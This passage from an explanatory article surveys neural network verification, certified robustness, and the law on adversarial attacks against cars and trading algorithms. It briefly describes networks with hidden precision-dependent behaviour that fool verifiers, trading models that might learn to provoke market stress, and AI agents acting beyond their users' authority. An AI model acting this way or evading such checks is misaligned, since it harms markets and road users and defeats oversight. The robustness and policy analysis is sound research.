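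Random simulation was a poor substitute. It found an average of about 17 near-collisions in 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07 for the same number of encounters, and the simulation missed the cases at more extreme speeds.

Sensor errors and slow reactions make a proof harder because each reading could come from a range of true positions. Bak and Tran cite a method that can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. Researchers applied it to a simpler system with smaller networks and fixed speeds for both aircraft, and the analysis still took 227 hours of processor time.

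Verification tools can now verify some small control systems. Some VNN-COMP queries include a model of how the system moves. The best tools answered all 12 queries about whether controlled systems stay within safe states, and all 80 about the stability of a simplified drone. These systems have two to six state variables, and the results depend on the accuracy of the motion model. For the drone, that model is itself a small neural network that approximates the physics.

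### Rounding errors and faulty solvers

Most proofs assume that a network's arithmetic is exact, but computers round their results. In single-precision arithmetic, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> gives 0, whereas double precision gives 1. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, for speed. It checked for accumulated errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this did not guarantee correct results.

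Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that exploit floating-point errors and found some that contradicted a solver's robustness results. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposed a remedy using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the exact result.

Even a proof of robustness may not hold for the network a customer runs, because different computers may add the same numbers in a different order and get different results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular precision or order of operations. These networks misled every verifier tested. One possible solution is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. It should suit a small aircraft controller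 better than a large vision model on a graphics processor.

The problem also affects the competition's scoring. On 50 queries about an adaptive cruise control network, the winning tool proved 34 and refuted 16, while two others each refuted 17. At least one query therefore received both a proof and a counterexample, yet no tool lost points. The rules accept a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001, but such a counterexample does not count against a tool that proved the property.

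Solvers can also contain bugs. The tool ACT lost points for wrong answers on three ACAS Xu queries. On small vision transformers, it reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next-best tool reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warned that the benchmark might not expose faulty solvers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want solvers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

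### Certified accuracy on images

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, whereas a classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs. Image classifiers are therefore harder to verify, so researchers usually train them to make verification easier. Certified training calculates an upper limit on the worst-case loss, which adversarial training only estimates, and trains the network to keep that limit low. One way to calculate the limit is to pass the whole range of allowed pixel values through each layer.

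Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares several certified networks, and SortNet does best at the usual limit of 8/255. The table lists SortNet alongside two networks from VNN-COMP and the best uncertified result.

| CIFAR-10 network | Allowed change per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Proof |
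|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | No |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | Yes |
| VNN-COMP network | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Yes |
| VNN-COMP network | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Yes |

A better solver would barely improve the third row. The solver timed out after 1,000 seconds on only 1.34% of the images, so this network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The score is low mostly because making the network verifiable greatly reduced its accuracy. At 2/255, the solver timed out on 6.58% of images, so a faster solver could help more there.

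The guarantee also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. SortNet misclassifies about 45% of them, compared with 6.4% for MeanSparse. For most purposes, MeanSparse is the better network, even though an attack stronger than AutoAttack might lower its score.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at a perturbation size of 8/255. These methods design the network so that its scores can change only at a limited rate. If the top score leads by *m* and an input change of size 1 can reduce that lead by at most *K*, no change smaller than *m*/*K* can alter the answer. Checking this takes almost no extra computation, even for a large network. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended the approach to models with a billion parameters. However, with extra training data and further scaling, ordinary accuracy continued to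 rise while certified accuracy fell.

### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee for randomised smoothing, a technique that earlier researchers had proposed with looser guarantees. The method works with almost any classifier because it never examines the network's units. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class has probability at least *p*, no change smaller than

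$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and *R* is a straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The formula comes from the worst arrangement of the classes, in which a flat boundary separates the top class from the others. If a share *p* of the noisy copies falls on the top class's side, the image is σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) from the boundary. An attacker has to move the image at least that far before the top class loses its majority.

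With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a distance of

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

so the certificate does not cover that attack. It does cover changes of up to 5/255 to every value. But turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.73, so a sticker on a road sign is far outside the guarantee.

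Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so developers estimate a lower bound from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. The method gives no certificate if the bound is below 0.5. With these settings and σ = 0.5, even 10,000 identical answers would certify a radius of only about 1.60, short of 1.74. More noise would increase the radius but make the images harder to recognise.

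In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), a method that uses such noise achieved 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 3.5/255. It reached 32.7% on the larger ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1.5. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models, a type of image generator, still lead on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

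### Which parts of a car or trading system can be proved?

No tool in VNN-COMP proved any of the 45 robustness queries about three road-sign classifiers. The best tool found counterexamples for 36, so in most cases there was no robustness to prove. Tools proved 66 of 72 queries about a simplified object detector, but its images measured only 52 by 52 pixels.

Proofs about physical changes are possible but cover very little. In another set of queries, the best tools proved that 93 image classifiers would give the same answer after a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

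Proof is more practical for the parts of a car that act on a few numbers. The cruise control queries show that solvers can check a small learned controller, and engineers can verify override rules with established methods for ordinary software. For instance, they could prove that a car always brakes when its measured distance to an obstacle is too short for its speed. The proof would still hold if a striped pattern made the measured distance falsely short, and the car would brake unnecessarily.

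VNN-COMP has no trading queries, but the same division applies to trading. Limits on order size and total holdings are ordinary code that a firm can verify. Spooner and Savani's market maker uses only the time and its own holdings as inputs, so a solver could probably check, for example, that it always prices its shares to sell quickly when it holds too many. Goldblum and colleagues' price predictors are harder to verify because they have 6,000 inputs, and small orders fooled them so often that a solver would mostly find counterexamples. For a language model that trades on news, the required property can't be written in terms of the text alone, because reports can be false.

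## What the law requires of cars and trading algorithms

Nobody can yet prove that a large vision model or a price predictor resists attack, so lawmakers have to accept weaker evidence or require limits on the damage an attack can do. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires some developers to address attacks such as adversarial examples. But that requirement does not apply directly to cars or trading algorithms, which have their own rules.

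### What Article 15 asks for

The Act's strictest technical requirements are for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain products. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle.

The article departs from usual machine learning terminology by treating deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and limiting its robustness rules to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans count as ways to achieve robustness. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as adversarial examples. A provider could therefore rely partly on detection and a quick response instead of adversarial training.

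Article 15 sets no figure for any of this, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Until these exist, a provider has to choose which attack to test against, and the choice can change the result. The image classifier that Gonçalves and colleagues modified, for example, looked much more robust under one common attack than under a stronger set. Article 15 does not specify which result counts or whether either would be enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions. Nolte and colleagues wrote an earlier version partly to help the people drafting the standards and benchmarks.

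The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 without changing its wording, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A developer might therefore put off replacing a fragile model with a more robust one if the replacement counted as a significant change.

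The amendments also restate a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, including the one on adversarial examples. The effect of the adversarial examples requirement may therefore depend on assessors applying a law written for digital products in general.

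### Why it does not bind cars or trading algorithms directly

In the EU, an authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. Section B of the AI Act's *Annex I*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the main regulations on this type approval. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended AI Act applies only its classification rule, a new article on real-world testing and a group of closing provisions, so Article 15 does not apply.

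Article 107, one of the closing provisions, affects cars indirectly. As reproduced in DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, it requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain further type-approval rules on AI safety components. This obligation has applied since 27 July 2026 but has no deadline, and under the amending regulation such rules are expected only "in due course". The same regulation moved machinery into Section B but treats it more strictly, requiring the Commission to adopt corresponding safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

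The Act does not class trading algorithms as high-risk, however much money they could lose. The financial uses in Annex III, as SpringLex (2024) reproduces it, are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. A trading algorithm does neither, and it is not part of an Annex I product.

Even if Article 15 applied to trading, it would fit awkwardly, because it concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and a spoofer is usually entitled to place orders and abuses that right. Article 55 of the Act may help a little with trading agents built on language models. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially, but the aim is to find risks to society at large, so a model could pass and still sell shares because of a false headline.

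### Approving a car's cybersecurity

The main binding rules on attacks against cars come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations many countries outside Europe also use. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires two approvals. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages cyber risks from the development of a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. It then needs approval for each vehicle type, for which it must assess the risks, put proportionate protections in place and test them. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle. The manufacturer must then watch for new attacks and report at least once a year on whether its protections still work.

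An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including hacked servers, forged satellite-positioning messages and corrupted software updates. The entries closest to adversarial examples concern interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, such as holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention patches on road signs. Its remedy for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not help against someone who alters a public sign without touching the car. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, which could help, as comparison with GPS helped one of the agents in the Carnegie Mellon study.

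Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could insist on tests with altered signs, though it would have to decide for itself what counts as a pass. Authorities must upload their methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database before their first approval, and other authorities can comment. If they disagree, a UNECE working party settles on a common interpretation. This flexibility was deliberate. In 2019 a British co-chair of the drafting group said the group did not aim to specify technical solutions or list all risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

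In tests in the United States, two of six stop-sign patches fooled a production car every time. Regulation 155 does not apply there, but where it does, such a car could pass or fail depending on whether the manufacturer and the authority considered printed patches a relevant risk.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules come in two sets because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a technical regulation that countries can incorporate into their own law. The other, provisionally numbered 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. According to a United Nations notice of 30 July (2026), Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of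 the treaty's members object within six months. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026.

Both sets of rules centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also have audited safety management, credible tests, monitoring on the road and a data recorder, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft technical regulation set no single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

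A safety case can include evidence about attacks. A manufacturer might claim that an altered stop sign will not make its car drive through a junction without stopping, argue that the car checks signs against a map, and support this with test drives past newly optimised patches. Whether an authority demands such evidence appears to depend on whether it considers the risk unreasonable. A manufacturer could argue that the risk is small because there has been no confirmed attack on a car in service.

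The safety benchmark makes that argument harder or easier depending on how the manufacturer applies it. Under the benchmark, the system should be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, and would allow several approaches. A rare attack hardly affects the result if the manufacturer averages over ordinary traffic. But if it compares the car with a human in each situation, a car that drives past a stop sign with a patch on it falls short, because a careful human would stop.

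Roadside attacks could also go unreported. Another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the small computers that run a car's functions. A patch deceives the camera's software without breaking into any of these computers, so a manufacturer might not recognise it as a reportable threat.

### What the ISO standards add

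The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes more detailed engineering standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when a camera system cannot cope with low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, improve the design, and then use tests to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard suits distribution shift, such as Waymo's trouble with construction zones, but excludes cybersecurity threats. Regulation 155 mentions an early version of the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know about.

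ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the same kind of reasoning to AI components. It covers the choice of training data, safety requirements for the model, testing, and monitoring after release. It also calls for an assurance argument that connects this evidence to vehicle safety. A developer could include adversarial tests in that argument, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate.

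| Rule or standard | Main concern | Evidence | Required level of adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cyberattacks on vehicles | Risk assessment, protections, tests | None in the text; authorities choose their own minimum levels |
| UN automated-driving rules | Overall safety of driverless systems | Safety case, tests, monitoring | No single performance figure |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from an inadequate design | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Attacks are outside its scope |
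| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | Assurance argument | None |

### The American approach to cars

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of obtaining type approval, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls once the cars are on the road. In 2022 NHTSA issued cybersecurity guidance that comes closer to covering adversarial examples than the UN's list of threats does. NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs and inputs that cause false detections by machine-learning models. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how resistant a system should be to them.

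François Guichard, a UNECE official, told Xinhua that the United States had endorsed the UN technical regulation. The endorsement alone does not bind American manufacturers. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that countries may incorporate the regulation into domestic law once it is established. If the United States did so, manufacturers might have to present a safety case before a failure, whereas recalls usually follow one.

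### Limits on trading algorithms

The EU's main rules for firms that trade by algorithm are in RTS 6, a technical standard under the MiFID II directive on financial markets. Before using a new algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading to ensure that it behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must then introduce it cautiously, with preset limits such as caps on the value and number of its orders.

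RTS 6 also requires a firm to stress test its systems as part of its annual review, checking that they can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This test measures capacity, so a price predictor that fails on a few well-chosen orders could easily pass it.

Other controls operate during trading. The firm's software must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. It must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

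In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to a market to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also reject orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. Checks controlled by the broker would help protect a customer whose trading agent relies on falsified records, as in Yan and colleagues' test.

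Knight Capital's 2012 failure shows how much these controls can save. The firm lost roughly $170,000 a second on average. If an alert had come after five seconds and someone had stopped the system a minute later, the loss at that rate would have been about $11 million. The actual loss would have differed, because losses do not build up evenly and cancelling orders does not remove the shares a firm has already bought. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, but a limit protects a firm only if it is set sensibly and covers the system that fails. The SEC later penalised Knight for inadequate controls.

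Neither RTS 6 nor Rule 15c3-5 requires a model to resist manipulated inputs. An algorithm that spoofers repeatedly fool can comply with both, provided it was tested and stays within its limits. The law is meant to deter spoofers instead, by banning market manipulation and requiring firms to monitor their own trading for it.

### What financial regulators say about AI

Recent statements have mostly concerned shared weaknesses and excessive autonomy. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Limits within each firm only partly protect against firms amplifying a shock together, because many modest sales can add up to a sharp fall in prices, as they did in Wang and Saxena's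 simulated market.

In its December 2025 annual oversight report, the American broker regulator FINRA pointed to AI agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and suggested restricting what they can do. In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. Such tests could show how several firms' models react to the same false report, which testing each firm separately would miss.

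### Making the model robust or containing its failures

Containment has a great practical advantage for regulators, because an inspector can check it without knowing how the model works or who might attack it. Trading rules usually let the firm choose the size of a limit, but once it is set, anyone can test whether it works. The result does not depend on the tester's ingenuity, as it does when the test is an attack on the model itself.

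But limits stop only failures that look different from normal business. A spoofer who takes $200 from a market maker a thousand times may never trigger one. Tight limits also block good trades, and if many firms used their kill switches at once, they could leave a falling market without buyers. A trading firm can usually tolerate these drawbacks because it can stop trading and decide later what to do with its shares.

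A car has no equally simple way to fail safely. An abrupt stop can be dangerous, and stopping patches and projected stripes are meant to cause one. Operators can limit some risks by keeping cars off certain roads or lowering their speed. At half the speed, a car has a quarter of the kinetic energy, so a collision will probably do less harm. But these measures make the service less useful, and the car still depends on correct perception wherever it drives.

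Regulators therefore have good reason to put containment first in trading and to ask for more evidence about the model in cars. The present rules achieve the first aim reasonably well. For cars, they provide for this evidence in the risk assessment and the safety case, but do not explicitly require testing against adversarial examples.

### A test that new attacks do not outdate

A fixed set of attacks would be the easiest test to write into law, but manufacturers would soon train on it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on stop signs gave no protection against attacks that hid people from the detector. A regulator who tested only stop signs might have approved that detector without discovering this much more dangerous weakness.

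Regulators could instead limit the attacker's resources. An independent team would receive the finished system and a fixed amount of computing power and time, and the system would pass if the team could not make it fail more often than a stated rate. This test allows adaptive attacks and gives a measurable result, but the Go experiments show that it would still be unreliable. Tseng and colleagues needed more compute to adapt an adversary to KataGo's December 2023 network than to its May 2024 network, partly because of bad luck, even though the later network had trained on more attacks. With a compute limit between the two amounts, the older network might have passed and the better-defended one failed. Using several independent teams would make such accidents less likely but would cost more.

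Any pass would also have to expire, so a stricter rule could require a new test attack every year and after each major change to the model. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to keep checking whether their protections work against new threats, and to deal with serious ones within a "reasonable timeframe". The stricter rule could replace "reasonable" with a number of days. Under the present wording, it is unclear whether a delay like the one before Waymo's school-bus update would be acceptable if someone were exploiting the weakness.

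However, faster repairs conflict with careful approval. Manufacturers must notify the authority of any change that affects a vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority may ask for another test report before the approval covers the new version. Retraining a detector against a new adversarial patch could well be such a change. A regulator could let manufacturers immediately restrict where their cars drive, as Waymo did after the flood, and have the retrained model tested before it replaces the old one.
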